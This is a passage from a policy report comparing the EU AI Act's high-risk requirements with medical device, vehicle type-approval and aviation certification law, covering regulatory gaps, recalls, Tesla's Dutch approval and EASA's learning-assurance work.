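| Monitoring and incident reports | Monitoring plan, safety reports, fixed deadlines for serious incidents | Covered |
| Risk management | Throughout the device's life, for health and safety | Mostly covered; no fundamental rights |
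| Robustness and cybersecurity | Reliable, repeatable software and IT security | Mostly covered; no rule on tampering with training data |
| Technical file | Software design and validation | Partly covered; no description of training data required |
| Instructions for users | Purpose, intended patients, known risks | Partly covered; no accuracy figures for different groups |
| Human oversight | Design that limits errors in use | Partly covered; no rule that users must be able to override the output |
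| Training data and bias | No rule on training data | Omitted, except where clinical evidence reveals the problem |
| Automatic logs | No general duty | Omitted |
| Duties of hospitals and doctors that use the system | None at EU level | Omitted |
| Protection of fundamental rights | No separate duty | Omitted |

Article 73(10) of the AI Act already leaves reports of injuries and deaths involving AI in medical devices to the device regulations, and requires reports under the Act only for breaches of fundamental rights. Removing the Act's reporting duty for these devices would change very little, since hospitals and manufacturers would still report a missed tumour through the same channel.

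The omissions are mostly about how the AI was made and how people use it. Slides from a June talk, published by the German medical technology association BVMed (2026), acknowledge that device law covers the risks of medical software but does not explicitly cover risks specific to AI. This admission is useful because the industry wants devices out of the AI Act.

### How an average can hide a gap

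Without a rule on training data, software that looks for skin cancer in photographs could miss many cancers in patients with dark skin and still look excellent in a clinical evaluation. Suppose a manufacturer tests it on 1,000 confirmed cancers, 950 in patients with light skin and 50 in patients with dark skin. If it finds 912 of the first group and 30 of the second, its detection rates are 96 and 60 per cent, but the overall rate is 94 per cent.

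Article 10 of the AI Act would oblige the provider to look for this kind of bias and correct it. Device law addresses it only indirectly, by requiring clinical evidence that fits the device's intended patients, so a good assessor should ask about the 50. But no rule requires the manufacturer to break down its results by skin colour, and the assessor has no explicit right to examine the training data.

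Discrimination by medical software is a fundamental rights issue, but it is often also a safety failure, because a cancer that the software misses harms the patient's health, whoever the patient is. A regulator could therefore write a strong rule on bias into device law without mentioning equality. The Commission's proposal would allow such a rule but doesn't require it.

### Doctors and the machine's advice

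The Bundesärztekammer called for a reform of device law in 2022 and supports the bill's aims, but it objects to losing the AI Act's rules on oversight.

Its first argument is that the medical devices regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's "deployer", meaning whoever uses a system. The duties that Article 26 places on hospitals and practices, such as competent oversight and suitable input data, would therefore disappear. Some national laws, such as Germany's ordinance on operating medical devices, would cover part of the gap, but a patient's protection would then depend on the country where the hospital is.

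The second argument is that doctors are responsible for the whole course of diagnosis and treatment and can't delegate that responsibility to software, so they must be able to ignore or reverse its suggestions, or switch it off. Article 14 of the AI Act requires systems to be designed to allow this, whereas device law only requires manufacturers to reduce errors caused by confusing design. A device with a clear screen but no way for the doctor to reject the dose it chooses could therefore comply with device law but not with Article 14.

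The Bundesärztekammer also rejects the phrase "taken into account", because it would allow the Commission to lower the requirements. It asks legislators either to drop the move or to write Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26 into device law in full. If they do neither, it wants Article 5(8) to require the Commission to adopt the AI Act's requirements, especially human oversight, so that patients are equally safe. The association thinks such essential matters belong in the regulation and not only in delegated acts. EU law gives this view some support, since legislators may delegate only non-essential elements. A doctor's power to overrule a machine seems essential, though the Court of Justice has never had to decide whether it is.

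### Moving the rules or losing them

Manufacturers argue that moving medical devices to Section B would change which law contains the rules but leave patients as safe as before. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives two examples. The maker of software that helps pathologists detect cancer must already prove clinical validity, monitor the product after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. The same applies to the maker of a glucose monitor with AI, because the danger from the AI can't be separated from the danger from the device. MedTech Europe writes that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat the work without adding "a single meaningful patient safety check".

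The examples mention only duties that device law covers. But devices, like other Section A products, go through only one assessment. After the move, devices would no longer be subject to any rules on training data, logs or overriding the software, so nobody could apply such rules "coherently", the word MedTech Europe uses.

TÜV-Verband has campaigned against the bill since at least September. When EU health ministers met in Dublin, it warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that devices were about to leave the AI Act as a side effect of the reform. It has the same financial interest as TÜV AI.Lab, but the omissions in device law are real.

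Whether manufacturers or testers are right depends on whether Article 5(8) requires the Commission to adopt matching rules or only allows it to. If the Commission had to adopt them by a fixed date, as it does for machinery, MedTech Europe's description would be roughly accurate. The Commission's draft makes the rules optional, so patients would keep what device law covers and lose the rest until the Commission chose to act. Even if it wanted to act, it would need time to consult national experts, and manufacturers would then ask for a transition period.

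Moving devices to Section B would also give up the milder power in Article 2(13) before anyone had used it. Device law is the obvious candidate for that power, because its quality management rules could replace the AI Act's while the Act's data rules continued to apply.

### The law that would take over is changing too

A comparison with today's device law flatters the carve-out, because the same bill would loosen that law. GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), which represents Germany's statutory health insurers, counts changes to more than three quarters of the articles in the medical devices regulation. It warns of possibly far-reaching effects on patient safety and on the clinical evidence that manufacturers need. Several of the changes bear directly on AI:

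- Some software would move to a lower risk class.
- Notified bodies would check the technical file of only one representative device for a group, a category or even a manufacturer's whole range of low-to-medium-risk and medium-to-high-risk products.
- Manufacturers could rely more often on evidence that doesn't come from patients, including computer simulations.
- Certificates would no longer expire after five years at most.
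- Manufacturers would have 30 days instead of 15 to report serious incidents that involve no death, serious deterioration in health or public health threat.

The change in risk classes could matter more than the move to Section B. Device law has four classes, from I for low risk to III for high risk. Manufacturers generally need a notified body to assess any device above class I. Under the present rule, software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage the patient's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. This classification affects how much medical AI is high-risk under the AI Act, because Article 6(1) covers only products that need an outside assessment.

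If a program drops to class I, it no longer needs that assessment, and its AI stops being high-risk unless it has a use listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage. The Commission's future AI rules for devices would not cover the program either, since Article 5(8) concerns only high-risk AI. Even if opponents of the move keep devices in Section A, they could therefore lose much of the protection through the classification rules, which attract much less attention.

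Some of the changes would help. Manufacturers would have to report when hackers exploit weaknesses in connected devices, a requirement the Bundesärztekammer supports. Teams from several countries would inspect notified bodies at least every two years. A manufacturer could also agree in advance with its notified body on planned changes to a device, which suits regularly retrained software. Governments broadly like the package, but in the Council's June report several were wary of the combined effect of so many simplifications.

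### The implants that produced the present law

The 2017 regulations exist partly because the previous system failed. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared, and sold them to several hundred thousand women worldwide. French authorities stopped the sales in 2010, after surgeons noticed unusually many ruptures. The implants had carried the CE mark throughout. The notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had announced its audits of the company's quality system in advance, so PIP could hide the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived.

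In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled, in a German patient's case against TÜV Rheinland, that the old law did not generally require notified bodies to make unannounced visits or examine products. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. The new regulations made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years. The Commission now proposes to keep them only "for cause", which would bring back something close to the old standard.

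In PIP's case there were grounds for suspicion, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had inspected the factory in 2000 and sent the company a warning letter. A rule that relies on suspicion works only if the assessor learns of such grounds.

The PIP breast implant case was a fraud, while most AI failures will be honest mistakes, so the parallel has limits. But checking mainly documents is a weak safeguard in both cases. PIP's tidy files revealed nothing about the silicone it used, and an auditor can learn little from a well-written validation report about a model trained on the wrong patients. The move to Section B would take away device assessors' right under the AI Act to see the training data. TÜV companies argue for more testing, but one of them failed to detect the problem at PIP.

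The Commission's proposal would also change compensation law, which PIP victims depended on after the checks had failed. Bundesärztekammer recalls that French victims received money because France required manufacturers to have liability insurance, but the policy didn't cover women abroad. In response, the 2017 regulation obliged manufacturers everywhere to make financial provision for claims. The Commission wants to delete this obligation and the rule that makes a foreign manufacturer's EU representative jointly liable. Bundesärztekammer argues that legislators who relax the checks before sale should strengthen compensation afterwards, for instance through compulsory insurance. EU product liability law gives injured patients a claim, but they may recover nothing if the manufacturer is bankrupt.

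### What American recalls reveal

Europe has little public data on how AI devices perform, so the best evidence comes from the United States. The US has no general federal AI law, and some states exempt approved devices from their own AI laws, so the FDA's record is a rough test of what happens when only a sector regulator is in charge. The test is rough because European law requires more than the FDA does. Most AI devices in the US reach the market through a procedure in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an older one, often without a trial on patients.

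*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) matched the FDA's list of AI devices with its recall records. Of 950 devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024, 60 had been recalled a total of 182 times. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common reason. Most of the recalls involved products without reported clinical validation.

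A recall rate of about 6 per cent is hard to interpret on its own, because a recall may involve only a software patch and widely used devices draw more complaints than rarely used ones. The timing of recalls is more informative, since problems that appear within months are often ones that a proper trial would have found.

In *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (2024), Chouffani El Fassi, Abdullah and colleagues found no published clinical validation for 226 (43 per cent) of 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. They found randomised trials for only 22. Some manufacturers may have submitted unpublished data to the FDA, so the share of devices that were never validated is probably smaller.

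Both studies point to a weakness that European device law handles better than the AI Act would, because clinical evaluation addresses it directly. On this evidence, the proposal to accept more non-clinical data deserves at least as much scrutiny as the move to Section B.

A third study supports the AI Act's side. *A Scoping Review of Reporting Gaps in FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined the FDA's public summaries for 692 devices. Only 3.6 per cent reported the race or ethnicity of the people on whom the manufacturer had tested the device, and more than four fifths did not report their age. A hospital could rarely tell from these summaries whether a device worked for its own patients. Article 13 of the AI Act requires a system's instructions to state, where appropriate, how it performs for the specific groups on which doctors will use it,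 so the buyer of the skin cancer software would see both the 94 per cent and the 60 per cent figures.

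## What binds the AI in cars?

The AI in European cars has to pass type-approval. A national authority must approve a vehicle model, and each regulated system in it, before anyone may sell that model in the EU. Vehicles have been in Section B since 2024, so the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to carmakers only through vehicle law. Since July 2026 the Commission has had to take those requirements into account in only some of the vehicle rules it writes.

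### Two narrow instructions

The European Commission's *Article 107* applies the duty when the Commission adopts delegated acts on AI safety components under Article 5(3) of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the framework law on vehicle approval. Those acts update the list of rules that a vehicle must meet. The European Commission's *Article 109* applies the same duty to implementing acts under Article 11(2) of Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, the general safety regulation. Those implementing acts contain the technical rules for automated vehicles.

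Other powers in the two laws are not covered. In 2023, for example, the Commission used one of these powers, in the general safety regulation, to write the rules for systems that warn distracted drivers. A camera that detects from a driver's eyes whether he is watching the road is a fairly obvious candidate for an AI safety component, but the Commission could rewrite those rules without considering the AI Act.

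The Commission changed the rules on automated driving twice in March 2026, four months before the duty began. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* set requirements for cars that park themselves. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* added self-parking and driver assistance to the approval list for mass-produced cars. The Commission did not have to mention the AI Act in either regulation, and did not.

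The larger limit is that much of the substance of the EU's vehicle rules comes from the United Nations. Governments negotiate vehicle regulations in a UN forum in Geneva known as WP.29, and the EU then adopts them by reference. The March delegated act adopted the whole UN regulation on driver assistance by adding a line to a table. If Article 107 had applied by then, the Commission would have had to consider the AI Act when it added the line, but the negotiators had already settled the content.

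### The rules for assisted and automated driving

Four sets of rules matter most, and they differ in how much of the driving they leave to a person.

- UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road. Manufacturers needn't offer such a system, but one that they fit must comply.
- UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping. The car drives itself on motorway-type roads, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car asks.
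- The European Union's Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 covers driverless vehicles, such as shuttles in a fixed area. Manufacturers may register only 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. In 2026 the Commission lifted that limit for self-parking cars alone.
- UN Regulation 185 is the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. WP.29 adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN regulations usually enter into force about half a year after adoption.

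Amendments to the rules on lane keeping and driver assistance were up for a vote at the same June session, according to the Council of the EU.

A driverless shuttle with a valid approval may still need a national permit to drive, because the 2022 regulation leaves member states free to regulate such vehicles in traffic.

### From the safety case to the incident report

To get a driverless system approved, a company must first pass an audit of its safety management system, the procedures it uses to find and handle risks. UN News (2026) reports that under the new UN rules the safety management system must cover the whole life of the automated driving system.

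The manufacturer then has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Unlike the AI Act, the 2022 regulation gives a figure for the risk that may remain, which is, as a guide, one death per ten million hours of operation. No company can prove such a rate by test driving before launch. To show it with 95 per cent confidence, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death, which would take a fleet of 1,500 vehicles five years if each drove 4,000 hours a year.

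Scenario tests fill part of the gap. The manufacturer and the authority put the system through chosen situations in simulation, on a track and on public roads, and the authority also checks whether the simulator is realistic enough to count. UN Regulation 157 shows how exact a scenario can be. When another car cuts in, the original text requires the automated car to avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

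v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second and the other car's sideways movement was visible beforehand. The formula describes a car that reacts in 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 36 km/h, which is 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. The high-risk requirements in the AI Act contain nothing this specific.

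The 2026 rules for self-parking cars are looser. They list places where the tester must put an obstacle, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp, and the car must avoid every collision with people or objects in its path. But the obstacle is the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies how small that is. A company whose cameras often miss toddlers could in principle name a larger child. The approval authority sets the pass marks and can demand extra scenarios, so a careful authority would object, but this safeguard depends on the authority noticing the problem.

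After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles on the road. Under the 2022 regulation, it must report to the approval authority every year, and within a month if something happens that it needs to fix. The AI Act sets a shorter limit of 15 days for most serious incidents.

| AI Act duty | Vehicle rules | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Audited safety management and a safety case | Stricter, since an authority examines both |
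| Accuracy and robustness | Simulation, track and road tests | Stricter |
| Training data and bias | No general duty to check the data for bias | Omitted, unless a test exposes the problem |
| Logs | Crash recorder in all new cars since July 2024; fuller records in driverless vehicles | Partly covered |
| Human oversight | Monitoring of the driver's attention in assisted driving | Covered |
| Cybersecurity | Audited under a separate UN regulation | Covered |
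| Incident reports | Yearly, with urgent cases within a month | Covered, but slower |
| Models already on sale | New rules usually reach new types first and then every new vehicle | Stricter |
| Fundamental rights | No separate duty | Omitted |

Vehicle law gives old models a deadline to comply with new rules instead of exempting them. The distraction warning rules applied to new types from July 2024 and to every new mass-produced car from July 2026, so a manufacturer had two years to update an old model or stop selling it.

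### Who examined Tesla's system

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and changes lanes in ordinary traffic, including in towns, while the driver supervises. Tesla now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving, according to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group.

The approval needed an exemption. Two RDW officials explained in *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026) why systems built as one large machine-learning model, which turns camera images directly into steering and braking, may not fit UN Regulation 171. Engineers sometimes can't hold such a model to a fixed limit, and the same test may not give the same result twice. Article 39 of the framework law lets an authority approve technology that doesn't fit existing rules if the manufacturer proves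 it is at least as safe as those rules require.

RDW says it tested the system for more than 18 months. Tesla supplied documents on more than 400 requirements, according to Electrek (2026). In RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the authority describes what it did with the evidence:

- It ran more than 1,000 tests of its own, on tracks and public roads and in extreme weather.
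- It used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe and checked whether Tesla had collected them properly.
- Its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics, which compared cars using the system with recent Teslas that did not have it.
- It raised the frequency of Tesla's mandatory reports from yearly to monthly for the time being.

This is far more outside scrutiny than the AI Act requires of most high-risk systems. But RDW doesn't mention the training data in its account, and parts of the file are confidential. Tesla asked the authority to keep the file sealed, according to Popa (2026) in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*.

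The comparison may also make the system look safer than it is, because people who drive a test car know that they are testing it, while a customer who has used it every day for a year may stop paying attention. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC asked how RDW had assessed over-reliance during weeks or months of use, and pointed out that US crash investigators had just found over-reliance to be a factor in two fatal crashes. RDW has since softened its own claim, from "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April to "at least as safe" in a later explanation.

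RDW also reports that nearly 40,000 Teslas covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands after the approval "without any relevant incidents". That is encouraging but proves little about deaths. The Netherlands has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle kilometres, so ordinary drivers would be expected to cause about 0.1 deaths over that distance, and a system several times as dangerous could easily cause none.

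The approval could still change after April. The system originally let drivers exceed the speed limit by up to 50 per cent. In November RDW approved changes requested by Tesla that cut the margin to 10 per cent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*).

The exemption covers only the Netherlands and any countries that choose to accept it, until the member states vote on extending it to the whole EU. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), has been assessing the system for Finnish conditions. Emails from some regulators showed marked scepticism (Reuters, *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*, 2026), but Germany's transport minister backed fast approval in October (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*, 2026). By late November, 12 of the 27 states were in favour (Prior, 2026). Tesla needs at least 15 states,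 with 65 per cent of the EU's population. The vote could come at the meeting, which has been moved to 15 December (Reuters, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026). If the states refuse, RDW has to withdraw its approval within six months.

If they agree, Article 40 of the framework law requires the Commission to start adapting the rules to the new technology, so one company's exemption can become the standard for everybody. Gouweleeuw and Mostert expect a public discussion with everyone concerned. ETSC doubts this and, in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, urged the Commission to make these decisions openly.

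### Self-certification in the United States

Under a 1966 law, American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards. No federal standard sets performance requirements for supervised driving systems like Tesla's, so the company could sell its system to Americans without prior approval.

NHTSA relies on crash reports instead. Since June 2021 a standing order has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated or assisted driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The first figures, published in June 2022, covered about ten months and listed 392 crashes with driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas, and 130 with automated driving systems. The numbers don't show which system is safest, because NHTSA had no data on how far each system had been driven,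 and because Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers often learn of a crash only when a customer complains.

NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report a crash involving driver assistance just because the car was towed away, but they still must if someone died or went to the hospital, an airbag deployed, or a pedestrian or cyclist was injured. A fall in reported crashes after that date may therefore reflect the new threshold rather than safer cars.

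The order also depends on companies reporting honestly. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and the company left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA. It later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

Recalls are the regulator's main remedy. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to improve how its Autopilot system checked that drivers were paying attention, mostly through a software update. NHTSA opened a new investigation four months later because crashes had continued. According to ETSC, NHTSA was also investigating in 2026 whether the American version of Tesla's newer system runs red lights and fails to warn drivers when glare blinds its cameras.

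The American approach lets systems get their first test on public roads, but it leaves a better public record than the European one. Anyone can download NHTSA's crash data, though companies redact parts of it. In Europe, the monthly reports on Tesla's system go to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. The European Transport Safety Council argues for following aviation's model, in which independent investigators publish their findings, because a software fault in one car is a fault in every car that runs the same version.

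### The diesel scandal and the 2018 reform

European type-approval had already failed badly once. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned on full pollution controls only during them. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, some 8.5 million of them in Europe. European authorities had approved those cars. Years earlier, the Commission's own researchers had measured far higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that the Commission and member states had neglected their duties.

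The scandal shows that approval is weak when nobody independent tests the cars on the road afterwards. Incentives weakened EU approval further, because a manufacturer can choose any of the EU's national authorities and pays the testing firms that do much of the work. The scandal doesn't show that self-certification works better, because American emissions law also requires approval before sale.

The EU responded in 2018 with its current framework law, Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020. Member states must now test at least one car already on the market for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the year before. The Commission can test vehicles itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. Approval authorities also review one another's work.

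Manufacturers can still choose their approval authority after the reform. In 2025 a whistleblower at RDW said its earlier approval of Tesla's Autopilot had been wrong, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tesla’s Autopilot “approved in Netherlands through loophole”* (2025). RDW confirmed that its staff had disagreed but maintained that the system met the legal requirements. The dispute does not prove favouritism, but it may help explain why other countries want to examine the new system themselves.

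Machine learning could reproduce the diesel problem without anybody cheating. A company that trains a driving system on the published test scenarios may produce one that handles those scenarios well but similar ones poorly. Checks on the road and unannounced scenarios are the best defence, and the framework law and the self-parking rules provide for both. It is unclear whether authorities will use them often enough.

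### Gap, delay or stricter regime?

On the whole, the carve-out left cars under stricter rules than the AI Act would have imposed. An authority examines the system before sale, manufacturers can't keep selling old models indefinitely, and the Commission can impose much larger fines per vehicle. The carve-out also caused no real delay, since the rules on driver assistance and automated driving already apply.

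No authority has to check the data used to train a driving system. Moving cars to Section A of the AI Act's Annex I would have closed this gap, but Tesla's technical file would still not be public, because the Act keeps such files confidential too.

The gap matters most for exemptions like Tesla's. RDW had to set aside specific limits because a learned system couldn't be held to them, and data quality is one of the few things an assessor can still examine without those limits. The Commission could ask for a data quality check when it adapts the rules under Article 40. But if it does so by changing UN Regulation 171, governments will negotiate the text in Geneva, where Articles 107 and 109 don't apply.

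## What binds the AI in aircraft?

The AI in an aircraft has to pass the same certification as the rest of the aircraft, under rules much older than neural networks, none of which yet deals specifically with machine learning. Still, people who argue that a sector can regulate AI without a general law cite aviation more often than any other industry.

The argument rests mostly on the safety record. Airlines worldwide had seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024, a worse year than 2023, according to their association, IATA. An authority approves each design before it carries passengers and can order changes to every aircraft in service. After a crash, independent investigators publish their findings. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on certifying AI by statistical methods, cites aviation as proof that complex systems can meet verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds,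 and says AI regulation lacks them. This is only partly right, because aviation's quantitative thresholds don't apply to software.

### From failure conditions to software levels

Engineers first list what could go wrong with each function of the aircraft, such as the wheel brakes failing after landing, and rank each failure condition by its worst plausible effect. For large aeroplanes, the ranking determines how rare the failure must be and how carefully the company must write the software involved.

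| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives for the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in a billion, and no single failure may cause it | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
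| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | None | No target | E | 0 |

The one-in-a-billion target came from a rough calculation. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has around a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each a hundredth of that risk.

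A target like this suits parts that wear out, because a manufacturer can measure how often a pump fails and calculate how often two pumps will fail together. Software doesn't wear out, and a programming error is in every copy from the first day. The error causes a failure whenever certain inputs occur, so two computers running the same program will fail together. Testing can't show that failures are this rare either. By the same arithmetic as for driverless shuttles, a company would need to run the software for about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one computer.

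Aviation regulators therefore ask for evidence of how a company developed its software, rather than for a failure rate. The accepted way to provide that evidence is to follow an industry standard called DO-178C. Under a related standard for whole systems, ARP 4754, developers break the aircraft's requirements down into requirements for each computer. Under DO-178C, they then break those down into more detailed ones until a programmer can write code from them. Every line of code must trace to a requirement, and every requirement must trace to code and tests. Developers must remove any code they can't trace to a requirement, because nobody can say what it is for.

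For Level A software, testers must also show that each condition in a line of code can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a line lets the thrust reversers open only if the aircraft is on the ground and either the left or the right wheel is spinning. Testing those three conditions this way takes at least four tests. If some code never runs in the tests, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

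### Why a trained model doesn't fit

A company might want to use a neural network to find the runway in a camera image. The program that runs the network is a short loop that multiplies and adds numbers, and a programmer can easily trace each line to a requirement. But the network's behaviour comes from its weights, the millions of numbers set by training, and nobody can trace the value of an individual weight to a requirement.

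Test coverage also becomes uninformative. Processing a single photograph can execute every line of the program, so the company could report complete coverage after one test and know almost nothing about how the network handles fog.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that describes the link between requirements and implementation in neural networks as "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper also says that neural networks break DO-178C's assumption that the same input always gives the same output, but a network whose weights no longer change can be as repeatable as any other program. The problem is instead that it can give the same wrong answer every time for an image nobody tested, and tracing requirements to the implementation won't reveal the error.

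Mathematical proof can help in some cases. In 2017 Stanford researchers proved several safety properties of small, 300-neuron neural networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions. Proof methods have since handled much larger networks, but they need a precise statement to prove, such as "if the other aircraft is far away, don't order a turn" written as a formula over distances and speeds. Nobody has a formula for the set of all images that contain a runway.

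### What the European agency wants instead

EASA's approach, "learning assurance", applies the discipline of DO-178C to the data and the training process. The company first defines the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system will work, such as distances, angles, weather and types of runway. It then has to show that its data represent those conditions, that the model performs well enough on data it has not seen, and that the model remains stable under small disturbances.

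The hard part of learning assurance is showing that the data have no gaps. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA's guidance requires evidence of complete coverage and suggests dividing the operating domain into cells and checking each one. The number of cells grows very fast as conditions are added. Ten conditions with ten ranges each give ten billion cells, and a camera taking 30 images a second would need more than ten years to photograph each combination once. A company therefore has to argue that some conditions don't interact or hardly matter, and the assessor has to decide whether to accept the argument. Learning assurance still suits AI much better than tracing does, but it replaces a largely clerical check with a statistical judgement.

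EASA sorts AI systems into four levels by how much they leave to people, according to a summary it presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). Level 0 covers automated information that plays no part in decisions. At Level 1 the AI assists, for instance by marking the runway on the pilot's display. At Level 2 it acts under a person's oversight, as when it flies the approach and the pilot can take over. At Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention, like a freight drone that lands with nobody watching.

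The agency has worked through these levels in order. Its current roadmap dates from May 2023. A concept paper from March 2024 gave guidance for machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. A new version in June 2026 added Level 3, as well as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (reasoning with explicit rules). The agency took comments on the new version until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The papers aren't law, but companies can use them to see what evidence the agency is likely to want.

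Rulemaking is less advanced. On 10 November 2025 EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA describes them as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act (Articles 8 to 15). The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and models that learn from labelled or unlabelled data. It leaves out Level 3. According to Unmanned Airspace, a drone news site, it also leaves reinforcement learning, knowledge-based and hybrid systems, and generative AI for later.

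Comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026. As of September, the agency had not yet published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026, had not appeared by then either.

Much depends on that second proposal, because specifications of this kind are "soft law": EASA can adopt them itself, and a company may propose another way to reach the same level of safety. Binding duties have to come from the Commission's regulations on particular parts of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the mandate for this work, lists seventeen regulations or sets of rules that the agency intends to have amended, from airworthiness and drones to air traffic controllers' licences and ground handling. EASA drafts such changes and sends them to the Commission, which adopts them after consulting the member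 states. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a slide presentation by Waller, an EASA official, shows the present phase lasting until 2027, and the last of the seventeen may well take longer.

The industry standard that should supply the technical detail is late as well. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States has been writing a counterpart to DO-178C for machine learning. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) found the new standard still marked as a draft on 2 October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December.

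Companies don't have to wait for all this. Where existing standards don't fit a new technology, EASA can set special conditions for a single design, which it can draw from its concept papers. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first approvals to go to systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. Both are sensible places to start because they add a warning to an aircraft that is already safe without it.

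EASA's thinking goes further than the AI Act on the AI tools that engineers increasingly use to write code, analyse test results or check documents. Such a tool isn't a component of the aircraft, so Article 6(1) doesn't make it high-risk. Under EASA's approach, it may need no approval of its own if people verify everything it produces by independent means. If a safety-related task relies on unverified output, the company would have to qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk.

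### Six articles, then seven more

The legal basis for EASA's work is thin. Article 108 of the AI Act adds a sentence to six articles of the EU's main aviation law, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, using the same "taken into account" formula as for cars. RGPD's *Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* gives the text. Two of the articles concern the airworthiness of aircraft, two air traffic management, and two drones.

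This left out other places where AI could endanger people, such as an airport's system for spotting debris on the runway. In July 2026 the European Union added the sentence to seven more articles, on crew training, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers, and called this a "technical correction". But neither law mentions two further powers over pilots and cabin crew, which the table of contents in Gibraltar Laws (2018) lists in Articles 23 and 28. The omission is probably harmless, since rules on pilots' licences will rarely deal with safety components.

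All thirteen additions refer only to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, and none sets a deadline. They omit the Act's rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reports, but this matters less in aviation than elsewhere because aviation law already has strict rules on all three. A European company that designs airliners needs approval for its whole design organisation, and it must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most serious incidents under the Act.

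| AI Act duty | Aviation rules in force | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Safety assessment of every failure condition, which the authority reviews | Stricter |
| Accuracy and robustness | Certification tests; DO-178C for ordinary software | Stricter for ordinary software; no settled method for trained models |
| Training data and bias | None; proposed in NPA 2025-07 | Omitted for now |
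| Logs | Flight recorders in large aircraft | Partly covered; no rule on what an AI system must record |
| Human oversight | Cockpit design must help crews notice and correct errors | Covered |
| Quality management and incident reports | Approved design organisation; reports within 72 hours | Stricter |
| Models already on sale | The authority can order changes to aircraft in service | Stricter |
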